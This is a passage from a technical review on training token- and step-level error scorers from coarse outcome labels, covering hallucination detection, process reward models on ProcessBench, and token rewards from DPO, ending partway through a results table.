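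At least two datasets have the human labels needed for a proper test. In RAGTruth, a collection of some 18,000 language-model responses, people marked the unsupported passages. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) also has human-marked passages and scores detectors by both token and sentence. A researcher could reduce either set to one label per response, train on those labels, and test against the marked passages, as Goyal and Durrett did with summaries.

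Accuracy could be a misleading metric here because so few tokens are bad. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that RAGTruth has 13,277 marked passages, averaging 9.4 tokens each, in 2.3 million tokens. About 5% of tokens are therefore bad, so a detector that flagged nothing would be about 95% accurate. On another benchmark, the detectors in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) had accuracies of 95% to 96% but an F1 of at most 0.35.

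Tokens are also a poor choice of item for any method that assumes items are independent. In RAGTruth, a token is bad 90% of the time when the token before it is bad, but only 0.6% of the time when the token before it is good. Sentences or claims would be closer to independent.

Other recent detectors get token labels without solving this problem. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model criticise each response several times and mark the errors. When *CORTEX* (2026) has only sentence labels, it labels every token in a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. If only five of a sentence's 25 tokens are wrong, the other 20 are mislabelled.

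### Tumour patches in tissue images

In *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020) studied the attention network of Ilse and colleagues on images of colon and breast tissue. The coarse label records whether an image contains any cancerous patch, and the held-back labels are for individual patches. Shin, Cho and colleagues argue that the network classifies images better than older methods that score each patch, but that it focuses on the few most distinctive cancerous patches and treats the others as healthy.

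The presence label doesn't penalize such misses. The colon images with cancer had more cancerous patches to miss (53.5% of their patches) than the breast images did (8.5%).

Shin and colleagues kept the trained network fixed and adjusted the pixels of each positive image to increase the network's confidence in its classification. A penalty faded the parts of the image that didn't affect the result. They then recomputed the attention weights and report that these identified significantly more of the cancerous patches. The image classifications did not change, so image accuracy could not have revealed the improvement or the earlier problem.

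Attention weights are also limited as patch labels. Shin and colleagues rescale them so that the highest weight in each image is 1 and the lowest is 0. At least one patch will therefore be labeled healthy, even if every patch in the image is cancerous.

### Defects in human labels

Annotators often disagree about where the errors are. In the translation competition, agreement between pairs of annotators on which words of the translation were wrong ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal" in the sentence about the Serbian troops, but only one highlighted "20 August". *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) compares six sets of edits to one system's translations. Random guessing has an average precision of 0.06 on the set with the fewest edited words and 0.22 on the set with the most, so the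 heaviest editing changed between three and four times as many words as the lightest.

These figures measure disagreement but not its cause. The editor who made fewer corrections may have overlooked errors or had lower standards. Either way, one person may call a sentence clean when another marks a word in it as wrong, so a presence label depends on who gave it.

The item labels used for testing are also flawed. According to *Enoki* (2026), annotators often mark a whole phrase that contains a hallucination instead of the few words that are wrong. If they mark ten words and a detector picks out only the two that are wrong, its F1 is only 0.33.

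Properties of the whole response, such as its task and the model that wrote it, can also predict its label. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that in the RAGTruth test data, 64% of data-to-text responses contain a hallucination, compared with 18% of answers to questions and 23% of summaries. A detector that recognised only the data-to-text task would have an AUC of about 0.72. Recognising a model's style would also help, since *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the rate among answers to questions ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. It is a conjecture that detectors trained on response labels rely on these differences, though Raff and Holt's networks readily used a decoy of this kind.

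Length has a similar effect on any presence label, so a model could predict many labels by counting sentences. If each sentence has a 5% chance of being wrong, 19% of four-sentence answers contain an error, compared with 64% of twenty-sentence answers.

There is less evidence that one striking sentence distorts the overall grade. Angelidis and Lapata show a two-star restaurant review that praises the burger, the fries and the milkshake but complains about a half-hour wait. The wait evidently dominated the rating, but the customer may simply have cared more about it than about the food. To test for distortion, a researcher would have to change only the sentence about the wait and ask new readers to grade the other sentences as well as the whole review. The test would show distortion if readers gave the burger a lower grade because of the wait.

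Finally, a grade can depend on something that no single item has. When Angelidis and Lapata asked people to compare two kinds of summary extracted from the same reviews, 55% found the one made of clauses more informative and 36% the one made of full sentences, but 70% found the full sentences more coherent and 24% the clauses. An overall grade that includes coherence can't be divided fairly among the pieces. Omissions cause the same difficulty. In the translation competition, annotators could mark a missing word only by highlighting its counterpart in the source. Russian has no articles, so when a translation from Russian lacked one, there was nothing to highlight. A model that scores only the words present can account for a missing word only by giving some of them worse scores.

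## Step scorers trained from outcome labels, checked against human-marked errors

In mathematics, a program can check a solution's final answer, and an expert can often identify the first wrong step. Researchers can therefore train a step scorer on automatic outcome labels and test it against human step labels. Most of this work uses the test set from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which people marked the first error.

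### How people marked the errors

The problems come from four public collections that range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Twelve open language models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and half of the solutions in each subset have the right final answer. Paragraph length varies between models, so Zheng and colleagues had one of the twelve re-divide every solution into steps of similar size.

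The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could consult a reference solution. They marked the earliest step that contained a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misunderstood concept or a missing justification. Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three agreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% of the total, so the benchmark leaves out many cases that experts find debatable.

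| Subset | Faulty solutions | Clean solutions | Right-answer solutions with an error | Faulty solutions on which the first three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competitions) | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 47.8% |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions with a right answer contain an error. Some of these errors may be gaps in the argument rather than false statements, since the annotators counted both.

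The benchmark's F1 is not the usual combination of precision and recall. Let $a$ be the share of faulty solutions in which a scorer finds exactly the step that people marked, and let $c$ be the share of clean solutions that it approves. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c},$$

the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. A scorer that approves everything gets zero. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, when prompted to look for errors, approved every clean GSM8K solution but found only 15.5% of the errors. Its F1 there was 26.8, although the plain average of the two accuracies is about 58.

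To see how well a scorer could do with human step labels, Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' step labels for solutions to MATH problems. They counted "neutral" steps, which are right but make no progress, as correct, and removed training problems that appear in the benchmark. The scorer's F1 averaged 56.5 over the four subsets, compared with 42.1 for the best published open scorer they tested.

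### Scores from log-likelihood ratios

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, get step scores from an outcome reward model by choosing a particular form for its score. They start with a language model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and train a copy of it, $\pi_\theta$. The score of a response $y$ measures how much more likely the trained copy makes it:

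$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Training raises this score for responses with right answers and lowers it for the others. One version applies the logistic function to $r(y)$ and treats the result as the probability that the answer is right. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step has its own score:

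$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the reference writes a certain step 2% of the time and the trained copy writes it 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the step's score is $0.05\times\log 0.5$, or about −0.035.

With ordinary sums, credit can move freely between the steps of a trace. Here it can't, because the trained copy's probabilities for all possible next steps have to add up to 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total after $t$ steps is

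$$q_t = \beta\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right],$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. The proof is short. $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. When we average it over endings drawn from the reference, the reference's probabilities for the endings cancel. What remains is the trained copy's probabilities for all possible endings, which add up to 1, so only the ratio for the steps already written is left.

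Correct totals for every response would therefore determine the step scores, but these scores would measure prospects rather than correctness. The running total always lies between the average and the highest score of the possible endings. If two endings are equally likely and score 0.2 and −0.2, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the prefix scores 0.165, close to the better ending. A wrong step that the reference model could easily repair may barely lower the running total.

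The formula also holds for any two language models, including untrained ones. It relates a model's step scores to the model's own totals and doesn't guarantee that those totals are accurate. They can't always be accurate, because the probability ratio has to average 1 over the reference's responses. If the reference answers a question correctly every time, no trained copy can give all of those responses a positive score.

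Yuan and colleagues tested their scorers on choosing among finished answers. Jia and colleagues trained one such scorer on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and checked it against the human-marked errors, where its average F1 was 32.5. They point out that summing the step scores treats every step equally. Raising any step's score by 0.1 raises the total by 0.1, so a wrong answer lowers the scores of correct steps as strongly as that of the faulty one. The correct steps' scores rise again only if similar steps appear in solutions with right answers.

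### Scores from Monte Carlo rollouts

Another method runs a solver several times from each step to finish the solution, then checks the answers these completions, called rollouts, reach. A hard label marks the step as good if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, while a soft label records the share that do. A ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step requires 80 rollouts. Yuan and colleagues estimate that collecting such labels and training on them takes 38.8 times as much computation as their own method.

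Rollouts estimate the chance of reaching a right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct, so a wrong step can be labeled "good" and a correct step "bad". Suppose the solver still has a 10% chance of a right answer after a wrong step, because it may correct the mistake or make another that cancels it. At least one of eight rollouts then succeeds 57% of the time, which gives the step the hard label "good". If the solver has only a 5% chance after a correct step in a difficult problem, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the step is labeled "bad". With 64 rollouts, the correct step is labeled "good" 96% of the time, but the wrong step is labeled "good" 99.9% of the time.

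Zheng and colleagues raise two objections to labeling steps by rollout outcomes. The labels depend on the solver that produced the rollouts, so they may not suit steps that another model wrote. Language models also often reach right answers through faulty reasoning, so a successful rollout doesn't show that the steps before it were valid.

Math-Shepherd, a widely used collection of 445,000 solutions, has hard labels of this kind. Jia and colleagues trained a scorer on them with the same 7-billion-parameter model, and its average F1 was 27.8. It found 42.5% of the errors in GSM8K but only 4.2% of those in Omni-MATH, where it approved 91.3% of the error-free solutions. A scorer trained on overly generous labels would behave like this, but errors in olympiad problems are also harder to find.

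Refinements of the method helped to different degrees. SCAN, which adjusts the rollout labels for how often the solver succeeds on the problem, scored 29.1. OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to choose where to sample, scored 30.8. PQM, which trains the scorer to rank steps instead of classifying each one separately, scored 38.1.

### Scores from the weakest link

Jia and colleagues took the same Math-Shepherd solutions, discarded the rollout labels and kept only labels for whether each final answer was right. Their method, LCA, scores every prefix for errors and combines the scores with the softmax-weighted sum. It assumes that a solution has a wrong answer exactly when some prefix contains an error.

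The table compares five scorers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Zheng and colleagues trained the one in the bottom row, and Jia and colleagues trained the others.

| Training labels and method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, hard labels | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Final answers, log-likelihood ratios | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
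| Rollouts, ranking (PQM) | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Final answers, weakest link (LCA) | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

LCA's lead over PQM is only 2.1 points, and the accuracies behind these averages imply a sampling error of about one point for each. PQM also did better on both olympiad subsets. LCA's lead was clearer with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where it scored 37.6 against 30.9 for the next best method, log-likelihood ratios. LCA needed no rollouts, so it used much less compute than PQM.

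The scorer trained on human step labels still beat LCA, by 2.5 points on GSM8K, 14 on MATH and about 24 on the two olympiad subsets. The two scorers were trained on different solutions as well as different labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But PRM800K, the source of the human labels, contains only MATH problems, so the scorer trained on it had no olympiad problems in its training data either.

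#### What outcome labels could not settle

The softmax-weighted sum needs a temperature, and Jia and colleagues explain that held-back outcome labels can't show which one finds errors best. They tried twenty values from 0.1 to 2.0 on the MATH subset of ProcessBench and kept 1.0, which had the highest F1. So although LCA trains without step labels, its tuning used a thousand human-marked solutions. The other methods in the table that needed a cut-off score had theirs chosen on the same subset, so the comparison among them is reasonably fair. Without MATH, LCA's average lead over PQM on the 7-billion-parameter model falls to about one point.

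A higher temperature spreads the blame over more prefixes. As the temperature rose, F1 fell on GSM8K and rose on the olympiad subsets. The best value also changed with the data and the model. It was 1.0 here, 0.2 with PRM800K and a different model, and 0.03 on a collection of questions from 14 subjects.

With max pooling, F1 on MATH rose early in training and then collapsed as the network turned into a scorer of the last prefix. Outcome labels could not reveal this failure either, because the network's accuracy at predicting final answers gave no reason to stop training before the collapse.

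Jia and colleagues used the softmax-weighted sum but treated its weights as constants when computing the gradient. They did this because the ordinary gradient can push high and low scores apart, so an early mistake about which prefix is bad can reinforce itself. For prefix scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at a temperature of 0.2, the gradients change from −0.05, −0.07 and 1.12 to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. The loss stays the same, so the theorem about its minimum still applies. In a comparison on PRM800K, this change raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

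#### Near parity with step labels

That comparison came from an experiment with much cleaner labels. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 traces from PRM800K, half of them faulty, and reduced the human step labels to one label per trace, which recorded whether it contained any error. The presence rule therefore holds exactly, as it did when Goyal and Durrett derived summary labels from highlighted words. With Qwen3-4B, a newer 4-billion-parameter model, LCA scored 64.3, nearly matching a scorer they trained on all the step labels. It also beat average pooling, attention pooling and conjunctive pooling.

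This shows that trace labels can carry almost as much useful information as step labels if they record whether the reasoning is sound. But people had to find the first error in each trace to produce these labels, so the experiment didn't save any human work. LCA's result is also slightly inflated because it uses the temperature that scored highest on the test itself.

The traces may have been unusually easy to learn from. Zheng and colleagues note that in the second part of PRM800K's test set, every faulty solution stops at its first wrong step. If the training traces stop there too, only the last prefix of a faulty trace is bad, so the trace's label is also the label of its last step. Flagging only the last prefix was max pooling's mistake on Math-Shepherd, but it would be correct on these traces.

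Jia and colleagues again reduced step labels to trace labels for the questions from 14 subjects. LCA's F1 was 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a scorer trained on every step label. They chose LCA's temperature using separate traces with step labels, so it was not tuned on the test data.

The difference between LCA's 40.2 and its 64.3 cannot be attributed to label quality alone, because the two runs also used different models, traces and temperatures. To isolate the effect of the labels, one would train the same model on the same traces twice, once with automatic checks of the final answer and once with human verdicts on the reasoning.

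### A model that reasons before it judges

All the scorers so far read a solution and output numbers. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write out its reasoning about the solution, then a label for each step, and finally a verdict on the answer. They call this method TIPS. During training, the model gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, with no reward for the step labels.

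The training algorithm is a version of GRPO. The model judges the same solution several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If six of eight attempts reach the right verdict, the algorithm makes everything in those six, including the reasoning and step labels, more likely with a weight of 0.25. It makes everything in the other two less likely with a weight of 0.75. Attempts that check the steps carefully should reach the right verdict more often, so training should strengthen careful checking.

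Fan and colleagues trained on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems, labelled only by whether the final answer was right. Training raised the average F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length, from 60.3 to 85.2, and that of the Instruct version, which writes shorter reasoning, from 63.8 to 77.7. Two annotators, each with or studying for a doctorate, examined 60 solutions that the trained Instruct version had judged. The model had found the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38 of those.

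#### What the information bound guarantees

Fan and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why rewarding verdicts could improve step labels. Let $R$ be what the network has computed before it starts to reason, $Z$ the reasoning it writes, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome, and $P_e$ the share of wrong verdicts. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R) \ge H(D\mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the reasoning gives about the step labels beyond what was already in $R$. $H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome.

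$H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons. It is one bit if the model can only guess and close to zero if it can recognise the right answer without reasoning about the steps.

$H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. Subtracting it accounts for what the model fails to learn about the outcome. If 10% of the model's verdicts are wrong, this term is 0.47 bits.

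$H(D\mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew every true step label. It is small if sound steps lead to right answers and faulty steps to wrong ones. The counts in ProcessBench give a rough idea of its size. In GSM8K, 7 of the 207 faulty solutions have right answers, so once we know whether a solution is faulty, about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about its answer remain. In Omni-MATH, 259 of the 759 faulty solutions have right answers, and 0.70 bits remain.

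If the model starts by guessing and ends with 10% wrong verdicts, the bound is therefore about 0.42 bits on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH the bound is negative, so it is uninformative. Knowing where an error is, or what the question was, could reduce the uncertainty further and improve these bounds somewhat.

Even under ideal conditions, the bound can't exceed one bit, because the outcome is a yes or no. Reasoning that shows only that an error exists somewhere could supply that bit. Naming the first error in a five-step solution, or saying that there is none, requires choosing among six possibilities, which can take up to 2.6 bits. A model could also reach its verdict by solving the problem independently and comparing answers, without reading the steps closely. The theorem explains why good verdicts tend to go with some knowledge of the steps, but only experiments can show whether training makes a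 model better at locating errors.

#### When the step labels did not improve

In the most direct test, Fan and colleagues removed the reasoning and had the Instruct version output the step labels and the verdict immediately. Its F1 started lower, at 47.5, and training raised it by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when the model reasoned first. Its outcome accuracy fell by 5.6 points, whereas with reasoning it rose by 17.6.

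This supports the idea that the gains come through the reasoning, but training also faced a more mechanical obstacle because, without reasoning, the model gave nearly the same output on every attempt. When all the attempts in a group get the same reward, none differs from the average, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. A model that judges directly might therefore still be able to learn from outcomes by some other method.

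Training that improves a model's verdicts on whole solutions also doesn't always improve its step labels. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its accuracy on outcomes rose quickly, but its F1 on errors peaked early and then fell. A version first trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, improved on both measures and kept its gains. They attribute the difference to the weaker model learning to tell whether a solution was wrong without learning where.

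As with max pooling, the quantity being optimized improved while the step scores got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the responses start to get shorter. This rule needs no step labels and helped in their experiments, but checking whether it worked on a new task would require some human-marked solutions.

The gains were smaller for software agents that search the web or use tools. Fan and colleagues trained on 2,905 agent traces and measured how often the model found an agent's first error. The Thinking version improved from 43.7% to 49.1% and the Instruct version from 42.5% to 45.0%. A larger model improved from 41.5% to 46.0% on average but dropped 3.2 points on one of the four sets of tasks. Fan and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail by leaving out an action or gathering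 too little evidence, even if no step it took is clearly wrong. Translations with missing words caused the same difficulty.

### How much the backbone already knew

A scorer is built from an existing model, called its backbone, and a good backbone already has a lot of ability. The table shows how five scorers built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 performed in Fan and colleagues' tests.

| Scorer | Outcome-labelled traces | Average F1 |
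|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratios | 3,200 | 26.7 |
| Log-likelihood ratios | 197,000 | 41.5 |
| Prompted to reason and judge, after extra training in solving problems | none | 62.8 |
| Prompted to reason and judge, no further training | none | 63.8 |
| Trained to reason and judge (TIPS) | 3,200 | 77.7 |

Asking the model to find the error worked much better than training it on 197,000 labelled traces to output log-likelihood ratios. TIPS had most of its final score before training, and the labels added at most the remaining 14 points.

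Training on the labels probably helped the model apply its existing mathematical ability to checking someone else's work. It is unlikely to have added much to that ability, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so all 3,200 carry at most 400 bytes. The second control in the table fits this explanation. Training the model to solve problems raised its score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 55.8%, but slightly lowered its F1 on errors. TIPS left the AIME score unchanged.

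The Thinking version's result is harder to explain, because before training it solved 80% of the AIME problems but had an F1 of only 52.1 on errors in grade-school solutions. A model that good at mathematics probably wasn't missing arithmetic mistakes. It may have applied a stricter standard than the annotators, or failed to give its judgement in the required form. Outcome rewards could correct either problem, so part of the 25-point gain may have come from learning the task's conventions. Training the model on shuffled outcome labels would help separate these explanations, because any improvement that remained could not come from the labels' content.

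Prior ability also matters for log-likelihood ratios. Yuan and colleagues found that the plain log-probabilities of their untrained reference model worked fairly well for choosing among answers. They suggest that this model already tends to give good steps high probabilities.

TIPS's score of 85.2, against 56.5 for the scorer trained on PRM800K, does not establish that outcome labels are better than human step labels, because the PRM800K scorer has an older backbone and judges each step without writing any reasoning. That backbone scored only 19.9 when prompted to find errors. Jia and colleagues got a score of around 64 using step labels on the newer Qwen3-4B, also without reasoning. A fair comparison would train the same reasoning model twice, rewarding it for correct verdicts in one run and for correct step labels in the other.

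Some models do very well without training for this task. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a larger relative of the TIPS backbones, scored 80.3, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. Where such a model is available, outcome training should be judged by how much it adds to that model.

Comparing results across papers is risky even when the scorer has the same name. For EurusPRM-Stage2, a published scorer based on log-likelihood ratios, Jia and colleagues list an average F1 of 31.3, while Fan and colleagues list 46.6. On GSM8K the figures are 47.3 and 67.0. The scorer outputs a number for each step, and steps below a cut-off count as wrong, so the papers may disagree because they used different cut-offs. The disagreement is seven times as large as LCA's lead over PQM.

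SCAN's results differ even more, at 29.1 in one paper and 61.7 in the other. Here both the backbone and the training data changed, so readers can infer little about a score from the method's name alone.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A solution with a faulty step and a right answer gets the label "correct", so a scorer trained on outcomes learns to score it as correct. To measure how much this hurts, Jia and colleagues replaced some of the sound traces in their PRM800K set with faulty ones, which they still labelled as correct. With 20% replaced, LCA's average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. F1 was higher with 15% replaced (62.8) than with 10% (62.4), which suggests that chance accounts for some of these differences.

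Real labels may do more damage. The replacement traces contained the same kinds of errors as the traces labelled "wrong", so the network was still trained on many correctly labelled examples of each kind. The errors behind real right answers are likely to be more specialised. Someone who checks a pattern for three small numbers and assumes it always holds will often get the right answer, so that step would repeatedly appear in solutions labelled "right". Also, 20% is close to the share of right-answer solutions that contain an error in MATH, but well below the 52% in Omni-MATH.

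On this benchmark, a scorer that approved every solution with a right answer and located the first error perfectly in all the others would have an F1 of 98.3 on GSM8K, 91.4 on MATH, 86.1 on OlympiadBench and 79.4 on Omni-MATH, for an average of 88.8. LCA's scores are far below these limits, so most of its missed errors must have causes other than approving solutions because their answers are right.

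The Thinking version of TIPS scored 80.0 on Omni-MATH, just above the limit. It must therefore have found errors in some solutions with right answers, at least 6 of the 259 even if it judged everything else perfectly, and probably many more. It can do this because it labels the steps and the final answer separately, which lets it mark a step as wrong and still earn its reward for saying that the answer is right. LCA has to treat such a solution as error-free because its only prediction for the whole trace comes from the prefix scores.

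## Evidence from selecting and training with the item scores

Few tasks have human-marked errors, so researchers often judge a step scorer by how useful it is for selecting answers or training a model. In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes $N$ answers to a question, the scorer picks one, and a program checks it. In training, the scores serve as rewards, and a judge then rates the trained model's answers. A scorer can do well in either test even if its item scores are wrong.

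### The 2023 comparison

Much of the early evidence for step labels came from using scores to choose among solutions. Lightman and colleagues built their large scorers on the GPT-4 base model and multiplied the step scorer's probabilities to get one score per solution. When they used this score to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than *majority voting*, which picks the most common final answer. The step scorer's lead over both grew with the number of candidates.

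But the two scorers had learned from different solutions. Annotators had labelled mainly wrong-answer solutions that an earlier step scorer had rated highly, while the outcome model was trained on a random sample about ten times as large. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large step scorer in place of annotators. One model learned from the scorer's label for each step, one from its label for the whole solution, and one from an automatic check of the final answer. When used to choose among 500 candidate solutions, the model trained on step labels did best at every data size, and the one trained on whole-solution labels clearly beat the one trained on answer checks.

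Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two outcome baselines to solutions that reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. They consider the verdicts the more relevant baseline, because MATH arguably exaggerates this problem. The gap between step labels and verdicts more directly measures how much is lost by using coarse labels.

The step scorer also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Choosing among 100 solutions to each, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus questions, the outcome model got 68.9% right, well below the 80.0% for majority voting.

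A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final performance between outcome and step supervision on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger base model, much more human feedback and harder problems, any of which could explain why their results differ. They also credit the earlier study with showing that step supervision reduces incorrect reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer, a difference that final performance did not reveal.

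### Small gaps in selection, large gaps in locating errors

The 2026 results show more clearly how much the two abilities can differ. For each of the 500 MATH problems, Jia and colleagues had their scorers choose among 8, 32 or 64 solutions from each of three language models. The table compares each scorer's average accuracy over these nine settings with its average F1 on human-marked errors. All six scorers use the same 7-billion-parameter backbone.

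| Method | F1 in locating errors | Accuracy of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (LCA) | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| Rollouts, adjusted labels (SCAN) | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Rollouts, hard labels | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Rollouts, ranking (PQM) | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| Majority voting | – | 50.2 |
| Log-likelihood ratios | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| Rollouts, tree search (OmegaPRM) | 30.8 | 46.1 |

LCA leads SCAN by 11 points in locating errors but by only one point in choosing answers. SCAN and the scorer with hard labels are the two worst at locating errors, yet they choose better answers than every method except LCA. With LCA excluded, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.5, although five scorers are too few to establish a trend.

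The advantage of SCAN and the hard-label scorer makes sense because rollout labels estimate the chance of a right answer, which is what this test rewards. This can explain only part of the results, though, since OmegaPRM also uses rollouts and comes last.

LCA's margin over majority voting also depends on which of the three language models wrote the solutions. With 64 candidates, the margin is 12.6 points for the weakest model but only 0.8 points, or four questions, for the strongest. The comparison does not include an ordinary outcome reward model trained on the same final-answer labels, so it is unclear whether scoring the steps helped selection at all.

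Fan and colleagues report an even larger contrast for TIPS, the model that reasons before it judges. The Thinking version gained 25 points in F1 on errors, but its accuracy in choosing among eight answers rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. On MATH, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 87.4%.

TIPS improved answer selection only slightly, partly because only 78.1% of the problems had a right answer among the eight candidates. Even a perfect scorer could have gained only 5.3 points over the prompted model. TIPS achieved about 9% of that possible gain, compared with 63% of the possible gain in locating errors.

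Fan and colleagues' selection rule also gives the step labels little influence. TIPS first discards the candidates whose final answers it classifies as wrong, then picks the one with the highest average step score from those that remain. If it classifies the answers correctly, every remaining candidate is a success, so the step scores don't affect whether the chosen candidate succeeds.

In general, best-of-N tests only how a scorer ranks complete solutions. If one solution is sound and another goes wrong in step 2, a scorer that marks the error at step 2 and a scorer that marks it at step 5 will both rank the sound one higher. Max pooling's mistake of flagging only the last prefix would not change the selection either. In Fan and colleagues' run with a weaker backbone, verdicts improved while step labels got worse, so selection by those verdicts could have improved as well.

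### What direct preference optimization learns about tokens

Selection needs only one score per answer, but a reward for each part of the answer could help training. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It scores each response by the log-likelihood ratio that Yuan and colleagues later used for outcome labels, and trains the model to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

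Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO thereby learns a reward for every token. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token, and $s'$ the text after adding it. Let $r$ be the token's true reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training, and $\pi^*$ the best policy, given a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They show that

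$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the future reward that the best policy can expect, less the penalty. The learned score is thus the token's true reward plus the change in prospects that the token causes. The changes telescope, so this is one of the many ways to move credit between tokens without altering any preference between answers to the same question.

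A small example shows how much credit can move between parts of an answer. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and an answer consists of an opening and a date. The reference model chooses a specific opening half the time and a vague one otherwise, and after a specific opening it gives the right date half the time. A right date after a specific opening is worth 2, and everything else is worth 0. At the optimum, the specific opening scores 0.48, the right date 0.57, the wrong date −1.43 and the vague opening −0.95. The best answer's total is still exactly 2 higher than that of each other answer, but nearly half of that total comes from the opening, which was worth nothing in itself.

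A token can also have a negative score without being faulty. The scores, averaged over the reference model's own choices, are negative wherever training has changed the model's probabilities. In the example, the two openings average −0.24, although neither is bad.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether token scores could locate errors, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In a summary about a salary negotiation, they changed an offer of 38,000 to 250,000 and an "entry level" position to a "management" position. The token scores identified both changes and stayed about the same for most other tokens. This checks the scores directly against known errors, but only on a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a large-scale study.

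### Spreading a reward over the tokens

Common open-source versions of PPO put the whole learned reward on a response's last token. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) proposes *Reinforced Token Optimization* (RTO), which first trains a model with DPO and then uses that model's token scores as rewards for PPO. RTO also adds a reward for the whole response at the last token, partly to prevent extremely long or short answers.

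They offer a theorem on why token rewards should help. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, each with two options, and a token's reward is the logarithm of the probability that an expert model gives it. A learner that receives only the total may have to try all 1,048,576 responses to find the best. If the expert gives some response a probability of at least 1/8, a learner that sees the token rewards needs at most 16 attempts. The rewards are never positive, so once a prefix's probability falls below 1/8, no continuation can raise it to 1/8 again, and the learner can discard them all. The theorem assumes that accurate token rewards are available and doesn't show that they can be learned from preferences.

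Zhong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences from AI feedback. Another language model judged the responses to two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Rewards used in PPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
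| Response reward on the last token (standard PPO) | 19.5 | 16.2 |
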